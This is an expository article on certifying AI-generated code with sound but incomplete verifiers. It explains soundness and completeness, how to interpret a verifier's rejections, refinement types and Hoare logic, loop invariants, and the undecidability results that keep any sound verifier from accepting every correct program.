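# Certifying properties of AI-generated code with sound but incomplete verifiers

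## What a verifier's acceptance and rejection mean

Program verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a program does. It starts from a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. A specification usually consists of a precondition, which limits the inputs the program has to handle, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the output. A verifier is a tool that takes code and a specification and either accepts the code or fails to accept it. For decades researchers applied verifiers mostly to compilers, operating systems and cryptography, where a fault can do enough damage to justify the work of a proof. Interest has spread since language models began to write a large share of new software, because a model can produce code much faster than anyone can review it.

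### One function, tested and proved

Suppose a programmer asks a language model for a function that returns the largest number in a list, a worked example in *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal et al., 2025). The precondition is that the list has at least one element. The postcondition is that no element is larger than the result and some element equals the result. Without the second clause, a function that always returned the largest integer the machine can hold would satisfy the postcondition. The model writes a loop that sets a variable, `max`, to the first element, then goes through the rest of the list and overwrites `max` whenever it finds a larger element.

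A tester would run the function on a few lists and check the answers. Suppose the model had started `max` at zero, which is an easy mistake to make. The function would then give a wrong answer only when all the elements are negative. Among random lists of twenty signed 32-bit integers, that happens about once in a million, so a thousand random tests would miss the fault about 99.9% of the time.

*AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, gives the general formula. If a program fails on a fraction ε of inputs, and a test suite draws k inputs independently from the same distribution, the chance that every test passes is (1 − ε)^k. With ε at one in ten thousand and k at 1,000, that is about 90%. Getting it down to 1% takes about 46,000 tests. Good testers choose inputs deliberately, and anyone who thinks of negative numbers will catch the bad version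 of `max` at once, but this works only for faults that somebody has anticipated. Amrollahi and colleagues recount that the binary search in Java's standard library computed a midpoint as `(lo + hi) / 2`, which overflows on very large arrays, and that the fault remained there for nearly a decade.

A proof covers all lists at once by using a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass through it. Here the invariant is that `max` is at least as large as every element processed so far and equals one of them. It holds before the loop because the function has processed only the first element, and `max` is that element. Each pass preserves it by copying the next element into `max` if that element is larger and otherwise leaving `max` unchanged. When the loop ends, the function has processed every element, so the invariant implies the postcondition. This argument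 doesn't depend on the list's length or contents. For the version that starts at zero, the proof fails at the first step because zero may not be in the list.

Leonardo de Moura writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that testing gives confidence and proof gives a guarantee. But the guarantee covers the program only as the verifier models it. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) presents a short absolute-value function with a proof that its result is never negative, and compares it with the Java equivalent on 1,000 inputs. The two disagreed on one input, −2,147,483,648. Java returns that same negative number because its positive counterpart does not fit into 32 bits. The proof was correct for the unbounded integers of mathematics, and the test revealed where the Java code behaves differently.

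### Soundness and completeness

Fix a specification and consider two sets of programs. Let Y be the set of programs that meet the specification, and Z the set of programs that the verifier accepts. Wilf and colleagues define the two central terms as inclusions between these sets:

- The verifier is sound if Z ⊆ Y, that is, if every program it accepts meets the specification.
- The verifier is complete if Y ⊆ Z, that is, if it accepts every program that meets the specification.

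A program that lies in Y but outside Z is a false rejection: it meets the specification and the verifier rejects it anyway.

A verifier can be trivially sound by rejecting every program, or trivially complete by accepting every program, but neither would be useful. The value of a sound verifier depends on how much of Y it accepts. It cannot accept all of Y for every specification, because no verifier for a general-purpose programming language can be both sound and complete. The tools described here were designed to be sound rather than complete.

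A finite test suite, viewed as a verifier that accepts any program passing all its tests, makes the opposite kind of error from a sound verifier. If the tests' expected answers agree with the specification, the suite accepts every correct program but also some wrong ones. Wilf and colleagues give an example in which the task is to decide whether a number is prime, and the only test checks that the program answers "true" for 3. A program that answers "true" for 3 and "false" for everything else passes. A failed test therefore proves that a program is wrong, but passing every test proves little, whereas a sound verifier's acceptance is conclusive and its rejection is not.

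### Verifiers, proof assistants and certificates

Dafny is a programming language with built-in support for specifications. Its verifier translates a program and its specification into verification conditions, logical formulas whose truth implies that the program meets the specification. It then passes these to Z3, an SMT solver, which is an automatic prover for formulas about numbers, bit-vectors, arrays and similar data. Once the conditions are proved, Dafny can compile the program into C#, Java, Python and several other languages. Verus works in much the same way for code in Rust, a language for low-level systems software, and does all its checking before the program runs. With both tools, the programmer or AI system writes the specification and hints such as loop invariants, and the solver tries to complete the proof.

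In a proof assistant, somebody supplies the proof and the software checks it mechanically. Lean (2026) is both a proof assistant and a programming language, with one notation for code and proofs. Rocq, formerly Coq, dates from 1984. One of the first large programs that researchers proved correct with it was CompCert, an optimizing C compiler. The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. Both systems have tactics and other automation to help write proofs, but the proof kernel makes the final check of every proof. De Moura, who created Lean, says a proof kernel should be a few thousand lines, small enough for a person to audit.

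A finished proof of this kind is an example of a certificate, which is data supplied with a program so that a checker can confirm that a property holds. Finding a proof may take months of skilled work, or many failed attempts by a language model, but the checker does no searching and only goes through the steps. It also doesn't matter where the certificate came from. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore thinks proof-writing suits language models well, because if a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

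Proofs used to take too much work for ordinary software. Kleppmann cites seL4, an operating system microkernel of 8,700 lines of C, whose proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code. Kleppmann expects AI to reduce this work, and also to increase demand for proofs by writing so much code that people would otherwise have to review. In February 2026, de Moura reported that AI was writing 25–30% of new code at Google and Microsoft, and warned that review was not keeping up. In April, a compiler researcher's essay, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), described how an AI agent wrote a 7,800-line Rocq proof in about four days; a comparable proof had taken the researcher several months by hand. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*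 (2026) argued that the standard defences against cyberattack no longer suffice because AI now easily finds and exploits bugs, and announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. De Moura builds Lean and Anthropic sells the model that wrote its proofs, so both have a stake in these claims, but proofs of this size make the reduction in work hard to dispute.

### Three kinds of "no"

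When a verifier does not accept a program, the user typically sees an error attached to some line. The verifier may have found a counterexample, failed to complete a proof or timed out, and these call for different responses.

A counterexample is a set of values for which, according to the solver, a verification condition is false, but it often doesn't show that the program is wrong. Christakis, Leino and colleagues give an example in *Integrated Environment for Diagnosing Verification Errors*. A small Dafny program squares an integer a, passes a and a² to a method called `Max`, and asserts that the result is a². The assertion should hold because no integer exceeds its own square. However, `Max` mistakenly returns the smaller argument, so the failure at a = 2 is genuine. After the programmer corrects `Max`, the verifier still reports an error, now with a = 2, a² = 4 and a result of 2, even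 though the corrected method would return 4.

The corrected program can never produce those values. Dafny reports them because it reasons about a call using only the called method's postcondition, not its code, and the postcondition of `Max` requires only that the result be one of the two arguments. A result of 2 satisfies that requirement. Once the programmer strengthens the postcondition, verification succeeds. Solvers also sometimes return values that do not falsify the formula at all, for instance when the formula multiplies variables together.

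Running the program on the reported values can confirm an error but can't rule one out. If the assertion fails in a real execution, the program or its specification is wrong. If it holds, the rejection may still be correct, since the program may fail on other inputs. Christakis and colleagues address this with a tool that searches paths through the actual code for a failing input. In a proof assistant, one can go further and prove that some permitted input violates the postcondition, which makes the rejection as conclusive as an acceptance.

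A failed proof means that the solver stopped without establishing the condition, often because it lacked information. For example, Verus' *SMT solving and automation* notes that Z3 cannot in general find the invariant that a loop needs. In other cases the statement is in a form that the solver handles poorly. According to Dafny's documentation, Dafny can prove that clearing the lowest bit of a 32-bit number never makes the number larger if both sides of the comparison are bit-vectors. It cannot prove the same fact if the result is converted back to an integer before the comparison.

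A timeout means the search hit a limit. Verus sets the limit in units of solver work instead of seconds, so the outcome does not depend on the speed of the computer. Without a limit, some searches would never end. In another example from Christakis and colleagues, a method returns a list of factorials and the program asserts that the last one is not zero. The proof requires induction, which Dafny does not attempt there unprompted, and the solver keeps substituting new values into the same general formula until it reaches the limit. Because a timeout cuts the search short, it can also hide a real error elsewhere in the program.

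A verifier can reject correct code, so it is worth finding out why a check failed. *How to Investigate Unproved Checks*, AdaCore's manual for SPARK (a verifiable version of the Ada language), lists six reasons for an unproved check. Two are mistakes, in the code or in the assertion. The other four can occur with correct code, and they are missing annotations, limits of the tool's model, a timeout, and a prover that is not powerful enough. The manual also distinguishes a prover that reached its time limit from one that stopped earlier; more time can help only in the first case. In the experience of Christakis and colleagues, most spurious warnings come from missing annotations, which a programmer can supply.

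### How much one can infer from a rejection

The probability that a rejected program is wrong depends on how good the programs were to begin with. Suppose a model writes 100 candidates, of which 80 meet the specification, and a sound verifier accepts half of those 80. It rejects the other 40 correct programs along with all 20 wrong ones, so two thirds of the rejected programs are correct. A rejection therefore lowers the probability that a candidate is correct only from 80% to 67%.

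If a fraction p of the candidates are correct and the verifier accepts a fraction a of the correct ones, the chance that a rejected program is correct is p(1 − a)/(1 − pa). A stronger verifier makes rejection more informative. With p still at 80% and a at 90%, the chance falls to 29%. A stronger programmer makes rejection less informative. If 95% of the candidates are correct and the verifier accepts half of them, about 90% of the rejected programs are correct. So as AI systems get better at writing code, a rejection without a counterexample becomes weaker evidence that the program is incorrect, unless the verifiers, or the annotations that the systems write for them, improve too. A confirmed counterexample brings the chance that the program is correct to zero, however good the model is.

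Amrollahi and colleagues measured something close to this with Claude Opus 4.6, a model since superseded. It wrote code for 189 small tasks in Lean, and 142 of its programs passed all their tests. The same model then had up to 50 attempts to prove each of these programs correct and, if those failed, 50 more to prove it wrong. It proved 29 correct and none wrong, which left 113 with no verdict. Amrollahi and colleagues largely accept that most of the 113 are correct programs that the model failed to prove correct, and they found no errors in the cases they inspected. But they point out that a user still has no machine-checked reason to trust or reject any of them. Both points seem right. The missing verdicts are evidence that the model is limited as a prover, but they provide very little evidence about the quality of its code.

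Wilf and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on programs that Verus had accepted. They avoided methods that also penalise rejected programs, because a rejected program may still be correct.

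## Stating program properties as types and as logical formulas

A specification can be a type attached to a function or a value, or a precondition and a postcondition written as logical formulas. Lean and Rocq express everything as types, while Dafny and Verus mostly use formulas. *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness* (Timany, Krebbers and colleagues, 2024) quotes John Reynolds's 2002 remark that types and assertions may have similar meanings, but researchers developed them quite separately. For simple programs both approaches lead to the same formulas. They differ in which properties are easy to state and in how much the author has to write.

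### Types as sets of programs

A type checker applies typing rules to the text of a program without running it. For example, the rule for function calls is that if f has type A → B (it takes an A and returns a B) and a has type A, then f(a) has type B.

One can also define a type by behaviour, without mentioning the rules. The type `int` is then the set of programs that never go wrong and that produce an integer if they finish. Going wrong means reaching a step that the language gives no meaning to, such as calling a number as if it were a function. The type A → B is the set of functions whose calls behave as a B whenever the argument behaves as an A. Timany and colleagues call membership in such a set semantic typing, and call a derivation by the rules syntactic typing. *An Introduction to Logical Relations* (2019) maps each type to a set of values in this way and deliberately does not require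 the values to pass the type checker. With that requirement, one would again have to prove that programs stay well typed as they run.

Soundness connects the two kinds of typing. It means that if the rules give a program the type A, the program belongs to the set that A denotes. The proof has one lemma for each rule. For function calls, the lemma is that if f belongs to the set for A → B and a belongs to the set for A, then f(a) behaves as a B, which follows from the definition of A → B. Induction then extends the result to every program that the checker accepts.

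The converse fails, because a type checker can reject a program that behaves correctly. The program `if 1 < 2 then 5 else "five"` always returns 5, so by its behaviour it is an `int`. But the usual rule for conditionals requires both branches to have the same type, and one of these is a string, so the checker rejects the program. A more sophisticated checker could evaluate `1 < 2`, but the condition in another program might be a deep mathematical fact. Timany and colleagues define an assertion using a similar conditional, whose `else` branch applies the number 42 to itself. This is meaningless, so the program is safe exactly when the condition always holds. Deciding whether a program is safe can therefore be as hard as proving any property that can be written as a test, and they accept that no algorithm can check semantic typing in general.

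Proofs based on behaviour go back to Robin Milner's 1978 work. The most common method today is instead to show that a well-typed program can always take another step unless it has finished, and that it is still well typed afterwards. This method can be awkward because a program may pass through intermediate states that the rules reject even though nothing goes wrong. *Revisiting Soundness for Occurrence Typing, Semantically* (2026) addresses this problem for occurrence typing, in which the checker gives a variable a narrower type after the program has tested it. Earlier soundness proofs added special rules for these states. The paper gives a proof based on behaviour, checked in Lean, that does not need those rules.

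### Refinement types

Ordinary types do not exclude division by zero, because zero is an `int`. A refinement type restricts an ordinary type with a logical condition. In Jhala and Vazou's tutorial *Refinement Types* (2020), the non-negative integers are `int{v | 0 ≤ v}`, where `v` is the value being constrained. A function that reads an array can require a non-negative index below the array's length, and the type checker then rules out reads beyond the end.

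One refinement type is a subtype of another when its predicate logically implies the other's. The positive integers `int{v | 0 < v}` are a subtype of the non-negative integers because 0 < v implies 0 ≤ v for every v. For functions, the implication between argument types is reversed, since a replacement function must accept every argument the original did. Suppose a program needs a function from non-negative integers to non-negative integers, and the author supplies one that takes any integer x and returns x + 1. The checker must confirm that every non-negative integer is an integer, which is trivial, and that 0 ≤ x and y = x + 1 together imply 0 ≤ y.

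The checker passes implications like these, called verification conditions, to an SMT solver. Jhala and Vazou restrict them to a decidable logic, mainly linear arithmetic without quantifiers inside the refinements, so that the verdict does not depend on one solver's heuristics. A correct program can still fail to type-check, because the typing rules may discard information before the solver receives the problem.

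### The absolute-value function

The absolute-value function shows how this can happen. In simplified notation, the code and its type are:

```
abs : x:int → int{v | 0 ≤ v}
abs(x) = if 0 ≤ x then x else 0 − x
```

The rule for conditionals checks each branch under the assumption that leads to it. In the `then` branch the program returns x itself, so the result v equals x. In the `else` branch it returns 0 − x. This gives two verification conditions:

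- `then` branch: for all x and v, if 0 ≤ x and v = x, then 0 ≤ v.
- `else` branch: for all x and v, if x < 0 and v = 0 − x, then 0 ≤ v.

Both are true of the mathematical integers, so the checker accepts `abs`.

The equation v = x depends on a detail of the typing rules. The simplest rule for a variable gives it the type from its declaration, here `int`, which does not specify which integer it is. Under that rule, the `then` branch would require that 0 ≤ x implies 0 ≤ v for every integer v. This is false when x = 5 and v = −1, so the checker would reject a correct program. Jhala and Vazou avoid this by giving each use of x the type "an integer equal to x".

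Neither version of the rule accounts for machine arithmetic. Vojdani's test of the Java version showed that negating the smallest 32-bit integer, −2³¹, gives −2³¹ again, because subtraction wraps around when the result does not fit in 32 bits. This is the only negative 32-bit input for which the condition for the `else` branch is false.

The error comes from the type of subtraction. Jhala and Vazou give it a type under which the result is exactly x − y, and note that soundness depends on the assumption that such built-in operations satisfy their types. To catch overflow, an author can give subtraction a stricter type that requires the exact result to fit into 32 bits. The checker then rejects `abs` until its author excludes −2³¹ from the inputs or returns a wider integer.

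### Dependent types and proofs as programs

The type of `abs` could also require that x ≤ v, which would make the result's type depend on the argument. A type that depends on a value is called a dependent type. Lean and Rocq extend this idea by treating each proposition as a type and its proofs as the programs of that type. A proof that P implies Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that every integer has a larger one is a function that takes an integer n and returns both n + 1 and a proof that n < n + 1. Checking a proof therefore means type-checking a program.

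A function used as a proof has to terminate. In *Refinement Reflection*, Vazou, Tondwalkar and colleagues (2017) give the example of a function `diverge`, which only calls itself and whose type asserts that x = 0 for every integer x. Since `diverge` never returns, it never returns a wrong result, so a checker that ignored termination would accept it as a proof of this false statement. Their tool, Liquid Haskell, adds refinement types to Haskell and by default requires proof that functions terminate.

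*Explicit Refinement Types* (Ghalayini and Krishnaswami, 2023) combines refinement types with proofs as programs in a small language called λert. A member of the type {x : A | φ} is a pair of a value and a proof that φ holds of it. λert doesn't use an SMT solver, so conditions can use quantifiers freely, and programmers can prove them by induction. However, programmers must prove everything by hand, and even n + 0 = n requires induction.

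Ghalayini and Krishnaswami prove λert sound in three stages:

1. **Erasure.** They delete the proofs and conditions from a program. The type {x : A | φ} becomes A, and a pair of a value and a proof becomes the value. Variables that occur only in specifications, known as ghost variables, become a dummy value. What remains is always a well-typed program in the simply typed lambda calculus, a minimal functional language, extended here with a command that stops with an error.
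2. **Denotational semantics.** They assign each erased program a mathematical function from the values of its variables to a result or an error. Each refined type then denotes a subset of the possible results. For {x : A | φ}, the subset contains the members of A that satisfy φ. For a function type, it contains the functions that send every permitted argument to a permitted result and never to an error.
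3. **The theorem.** If the rules give a program the type A, and its variables take values permitted by their own types, then the result of the erased program lies in the subset for A. The proof is again by induction over the typing rules.

It follows that no well-typed program stops with an error and that nobody can prove a false proposition in λert. Ghalayini and Krishnaswami formalised the argument in about 15,800 lines of Lean.

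Erasure also prevents a program from computing its result with values meant only for specification. Suppose a function must return the length of a list whose type mentions its length n. In a system without ghost variables, the function could return n. In λert, n does not exist when the program runs, so the function has to go through the list.

Because its semantics is deliberately simple, λert does not count the identity function and `abs` as equal functions on the positive integers. They agree on all positive integers, but their erased versions differ on negative ones. The language also lacks unrestricted recursion, so the theorem does not yet cover ordinary programs that may run forever.

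### Hoare triples and weakest preconditions

The logical approach goes back to work by Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare in the late 1960s. A Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that if the precondition P holds before the command C runs, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q holds afterwards. This property is called partial correctness, and total correctness also requires that C finishes.

Edsger Dijkstra turned the checking of triples into a calculation. The weakest precondition wp(C, Q) describes all the starting states from which C is certain to finish in a state satisfying Q. To verify C, one computes wp(C, Q) and proves that P implies it. For code without loops, three rules do most of the work:

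- Assignment: wp(x := e, Q) is Q with e in place of x.
- Sequence: wp(C; D, Q) = wp(C, wp(D, Q)).
- Conditional: wp(if b then C else D, Q) = (b ⇒ wp(C, Q)) ∧ (¬b ⇒ wp(D, Q)).

Suppose `abs` stores its result in a variable r, and the postcondition is 0 ≤ r. The rules give (0 ≤ x ⇒ 0 ≤ x) ∧ (x < 0 ⇒ 0 ≤ 0 − x), the same formula the type checker produced, with v replaced by its value. Over the mathematical integers this formula is always true, so the function needs no precondition. With 32-bit wraparound it simplifies to x ≠ −2³¹, which is the exact precondition the author left out.

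The agreement with the type checker reflects a similarity between Hoare logic and type systems. Hoare logic's rule of consequence lets one replace a precondition with a stronger one and a postcondition with a weaker one. Jhala and Vazou compare this rule to subtyping, since both rest on implication. Ghalayini and Krishnaswami go further and treat Hoare logic as a refinement type system for a language with only one type. In practice, however, a formula in a triple typically describes the whole program state, which suits code that keeps changing its variables. A type describes one value at a time, which makes it easier to specify a function that takes other functions as arguments.

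### Why loops need second-order logic

A loop may make any number of passes, so unfolding it with the rules above might never end. A loop invariant solves the problem. Take a loop `while b do C` with precondition P and postcondition Q, and write C(s, t) if one pass can take the program from state s to state t. The claim that the loop meets its specification, in the sense of partial correctness, is then:

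There exists an invariant I such that, for all states s and t,

- **Start:** P(s) ⇒ I(s)
- **Preservation:** I(s) ∧ b(s) ∧ C(s, t) ⇒ I(t)
- **Exit:** I(s) ∧ ¬b(s) ⇒ Q(s)

If such an I exists, the loop meets its specification, by the same argument as for the largest number in a list. Conversely, if the loop meets its specification, a suitable invariant exists, because the set of all states that the program can reach at the loop test after starting from a state in P satisfies all three conditions.

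A state, such as "i is 3 and s is 6", is an individual object, so first-order logic can quantify over states. An invariant is a set of states, so a formula that quantifies over invariants is second-order. Once the author supplies a particular invariant I, that quantifier disappears, and the remaining conditions concern only individual states. An SMT solver can often prove those conditions, which is why Dafny and Verus users write invariants. The invariant must also be expressible in the verifier's specification language, and this requirement leads to the notion of relative completeness.

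Finding a good I takes some care, even for a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n:

```
i := 0; s := 0
while i < n do (i := i + 1; s := s + i)
```

The aim is to prove that n ≤ s at the end. The candidate "0 ≤ i and 0 ≤ s" passes the start and preservation checks but fails the exit check, because it allows i = n = 5 with s = 0. The candidate "i ≤ s" passes the start and exit checks and holds throughout every run, but it fails the preservation check. It allows i = s = −5, a state no run reaches, and one pass from there leads to i = −4 and s = −9. The combination "0 ≤ i and i ≤ s" passes all three checks.

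The author can tell from these failures what to change. *Integrating Symbolic Execution with LLMs for Automated Generation of Program Specifications* (2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes invariants and a verifier tests them. When a candidate passes the start and preservation checks but fails the exit check, the system prompts the model to strengthen it.

A type checker has the same problem when the author leaves a refinement blank. Suppose the result type of `abs` is unknown, and another part of the program asserts that the result is at least zero. Jhala and Vazou put an unknown relation κ(x, v) in the blank, which gives three constraints:

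- 0 ≤ x ∧ v = x ⇒ κ(x, v)
- x < 0 ∧ v = 0 − x ⇒ κ(x, v)
- κ(x, v) ⇒ 0 ≤ v

Again, a suitable relation must exist, and here 0 ≤ v works. A solver can search for κ automatically, though it can only find relations that its method can represent. This search can greatly reduce the number of annotations programmers have to write. Ghalayini and Krishnaswami cite an early system of this kind that proved a set of array benchmarks safe with an annotation burden of only 1%.

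### Program refinement

A refinement type describes a set of values, while program refinement relates a specification to a program whose behaviours are all allowed by that specification. Program refinement can also relate two specifications, or a half-finished program to a more complete one. Using weakest preconditions, T refines S if wp(S, Q) implies wp(T, Q) for every postcondition Q. This definition also quantifies over sets of states.

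Denney (1998), in *A Theory of Program Refinement*, develops a sorting function from a specification in steps. The first version only specifies the result, a sorted list containing the same elements as the input list l. The second version is part code and part specification. If l is empty, it returns the empty list; otherwise it sorts everything after the first element, then inserts the first element using a function that is specified to put it in the right place but not yet written. This step is valid because inserting an element at the right place in a sorted list leaves the list sorted. The last step replaces the specified function with an insertion function from a library, which gives insertion sort.

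Refinement is transitive, so a chain of valid steps gives a program that meets the original specification. One can also refine each part separately. Denney concedes that this is more work than writing the program directly. For an AI system the extra work may matter less, and checking each step locates a mistake more precisely than checking only the finished program. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) includes program refinement in its roadmap for combining the two fields. However, refinement preserves only what the specification requires. If the specification requires only that the result be at least zero, a function that always returns 0 is as valid a refinement as `abs`.

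Denney uses refinement types as the specifications in this calculus. The same implication that underlies subtyping justifies replacing a specification with a more specific one.

### Properties that follow from a polymorphic type

Some properties need no formula at all. A polymorphic type contains a variable that stands for any type. For example, ∀α. α → α is the type of functions that accept a value of any type and return a value of the same type. In 1983 Reynolds gave such types a meaning in terms of relations. On this reading, a function f has the type ∀α. α → α only if, for every relation R between the values of any two types,

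R(x, y) implies R(f(x), f(y)).

For any value a, let R be the relation that holds only between a and itself. Since R(a, a) holds, R(f(a), f(a)) must also hold, so f(a) = a. The type alone shows that f returns its argument unchanged.

Suppose f has type ∀α. List α → List α, and let R relate each x to g(x), where g is any function. Then applying g to every element and then applying f gives the same list as applying f first and then g to every element. So f can reorder, repeat or drop elements, but it cannot alter them or base its choices on what they contain. If a language model writes a function of this type to reverse a list of medical records, a reviewer doesn't need to check whether it changes or invents records, but does need a further specification to rule out dropping them.

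The quantifier over R is second-order, like the one over invariants, but it adds no work for the author. Somebody has to find an invariant for a loop, whereas the property of a polymorphic function holds for every relation, because a theorem about the language proves this for all well-typed programs. The author can therefore choose any convenient R.

That theorem is stronger than ordinary type soundness, and whether it holds depends on the language. In a language where functions may run forever, f might never return. Timany and colleagues give a more destructive example, an imaginary operator named `gremlin` that may set any integer in memory to zero. The language is still type-sound, since zero is an integer. But a module can no longer rely on its private counter, even though its type hides the counter from the rest of the program. They compare `gremlin` to Java's reflection feature, which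 before version 9 let code access the private fields of other objects, with no way to prevent it. For languages without such features, they show how to prove that changing a module's hidden data representation does not affect the programs that use it.

### What the author supplies and what the tool automates

The approaches divide the work between author and tool differently:

| Approach | The author supplies | The tool does |
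|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and polymorphic types | Few annotations | The whole check |
| Refinement types with a solver (Liquid Haskell) | Function types, and refinements that the tool cannot infer | Infers other refinements and proves implications |
| Pre- and postconditions (Dafny, Verus) | Specifications, loop invariants and hints | Generates verification conditions and tries to prove them |
| Refinement types with explicit proofs (λert) | Specifications and every proof | Checks the proofs |
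| Dependent types (Lean, Rocq) | Statements and proofs, with help from tactics | Evaluates functions and checks the proofs |

Vazou and colleagues describe a trade-off between solvers and proof assistants. Solvers are good at arithmetic but weak on programmer-defined functions. Proof assistants can evaluate these functions, but the programmer must prove facts that a solver would prove immediately. Refinement reflection, their technique for Liquid Haskell, gives a solver some of a proof assistant's ability to evaluate programmer-defined functions.

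The running example is the Fibonacci function `fib`, with the type "non-negative integer to non-negative integer". An ordinary refinement type checker cannot prove that fib(2) = 1, because this type is its only information about `fib`. Reflection adds the definition of `fib` to the type of its result, so each call in a program gives the solver one instance of the definition. To prove that fib(2) = 1, the programmer writes a small program that calls `fib` on 0, 1 and 2. The solver then receives fib(0) = 0, fib(1) = 1 and fib(2) = fib(1) + fib(0), and derives the result by arithmetic.

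Longer proofs are also programs, in which a conditional splits the proof into cases and a recursive call supplies the induction hypothesis. Vazou and colleagues use such proofs to show that `fib` never decreases and that widely used Haskell libraries obey the algebraic laws their users rely on. They also automate the unfolding of definitions with a search that always terminates. They call the method complete because it finds a proof by unfolding whenever one exists. The verifier can still reject a correct program if the proof's author hasn't supplied the necessary case splits, inductions and lemmas.

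*TypePilot* (2025) asks language models to write Scala programs for the verifier Stainless, along with the conditions to be proved. A specification describes behaviour, so a program still meets it after a rewrite that preserves behaviour. The proof may stop working, however, because it usually follows the program's text. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (Mandiga and Li, 2026) tested original proofs, unchanged, on 458 behaviour-preserving variants of Lean programs from 185 tasks. After structural rewrites, the survival rate was 4.3% for the benchmark's reference proofs and between 13.3% and 26.8% for proofs by specialised AI provers. Only 46 tasks had reference proofs, so the two figures cover different programs, but the AI proofs also survived more often on matched tasks. An AI system that keeps revising its code will therefore probably have to redo proofs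 even when the specification stays the same.

*TrustedCode* (2026) uses types first and then formulas. A language model adds type annotations to AI-generated Python, translates the result into WhyML, the language of the Why3 verifier, and adds logical specifications. If the verifier reports an error, the model revises the WhyML program, up to ten times. The proof is about the WhyML program, so it applies to the Python only if the translation is faithful.

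## Why no sound verifier can accept every correct program

A sound verifier can fail to accept a correct program for four reasons. No algorithm can decide whether every program is correct, and some true statements have no proof in the verifier's logic. These two limits apply to every possible verifier. The assertion language may also be too weak to express the invariant, or the solver may run out of time before it finds an existing proof. These limits depend on the tool, and a better tool or a hint from the programmer can often overcome them.

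### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved, in a slightly different form, that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually halts. Suppose such an algorithm D existed. Then somebody could write a program G that runs D on G's own code, loops forever if D outputs "halts", and halts if D outputs "does not halt". D is wrong about G either way, so D cannot exist.

The same limit applies to safety. Given any program e and input w, we can write a new program that first simulates e on w and then deletes a file. If deleting the file is forbidden, the new program is safe exactly when e never halts on w. An algorithm that correctly sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would therefore also decide halting. Henry Gordon Rice generalised the argument in 1953. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether the function a program computes has a given property,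 provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. The theorem does not apply to properties of the program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines.

A real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking the theorem does not apply to it. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, and a run longer than 2^m steps must repeat one, so a verifier could in principle follow each run until it ends or repeats a state. But 100 bits already give about 10^30 states. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, accept the objection in principle but answer that nobody can carry out such a check on a machine with billions of bits.

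*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that a cleverer check cannot always avoid this much computation. Suppose a checker always answers correctly whether a program performs a forbidden operation within T steps. We can then write a program that runs this checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers well before T steps have passed, its answer is wrong. It must therefore spend roughly T steps on this program, even though the program's text grows only with the logarithm of T.

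### Properties with and without certificates

Rice's theorem concerns algorithms that work without a certificate. For the property "halts on input w", the certificate can be the number of steps the program takes to halt. The checker runs the program for that many steps and accepts if it has halted. Every program that halts on w has such a certificate, so this system is sound and complete even though halting is undecidable. Rice's theorem alone therefore does not show that certificates must be incomplete.

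Unlike "halts", the property "never halts" has no sound and complete system of certificates, so every sound system misses some programs that never halt. If a complete one existed, we could alternate between running a program for one more step and checking the next possible certificate that it never halts. Exactly one of these would eventually succeed, so this procedure would decide halting, which contradicts Turing's theorem.

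The same is true of partial correctness. The Hoare triple {true} C {false} requires false to hold whenever C halts, which is impossible, so the triple is true exactly when C never halts. A complete system of certificates for partial correctness would therefore include a certificate for every program that never halts.

Any sound verifier fails to accept infinitely many correct programs, since a finite number of omissions could be added to a list of exceptions. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one such program for any sound checker of safety certificates. The program searches all possible certificates for one that certifies its own safety, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the checker accepted such a certificate, the program would be unsafe and the checker unsound. So no such certificate exists, the search never ends, and the program is safe. Its length is that of the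 checker plus a constant. Pérez-Acle built the program for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and the extra code was 938 to 949 characters long.

A less artificial program checks each even number from 4 upwards and deletes a file if the number is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote, and a certificate that this short program is safe would prove it.

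Some properties lack a complete system of certificates even for violations. Suppose a program must publish the same output whichever of two secrets it receives. One run has published a 0 and the other has published nothing so far. The second run may be about to publish the same 0, or it may never publish anything, and no finite observation distinguishes the two cases. For the requirement that a program eventually answers every request, neither compliance nor violation has a complete system of certificates. By contrast, a finite run can prove that a program calls an audit function on a particular input before it writes anything. Pérez-Acle recommends phrasing requirements as visible actions like this where possible.

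### True statements that have no proof

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with checkable proofs and enough arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. For programs that must halt on every input, we can construct such a statement directly.

Take any sound system whose proofs a computer can check. Go through all possible texts in order and keep those that are valid proofs of a statement of the form "program p returns a number for every natural number n". This produces a list p₀, p₁, p₂, … of all the programs that the system proves total, meaning that they halt on every input. Now define

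d(n) = pₙ(n) + 1.

To compute d(n), a program generates the list as far as pₙ, runs pₙ on n and adds 1. Because the system is sound, pₙ really does halt on n, so d is total. Suppose the system could prove this. Then d would be on the list, say as pₖ, and

d(k) = pₖ(k) + 1 = d(k) + 1,

which is impossible. So d halts on every input, and the system cannot prove it.

The argument above proves that d is total, but it assumes that the system is sound. The system cannot prove that assumption, since a system of this kind cannot prove even its own consistency. If we add the assumption as a new axiom, the stronger system can prove that d is total, but the same construction produces another total program that the stronger system cannot prove total.

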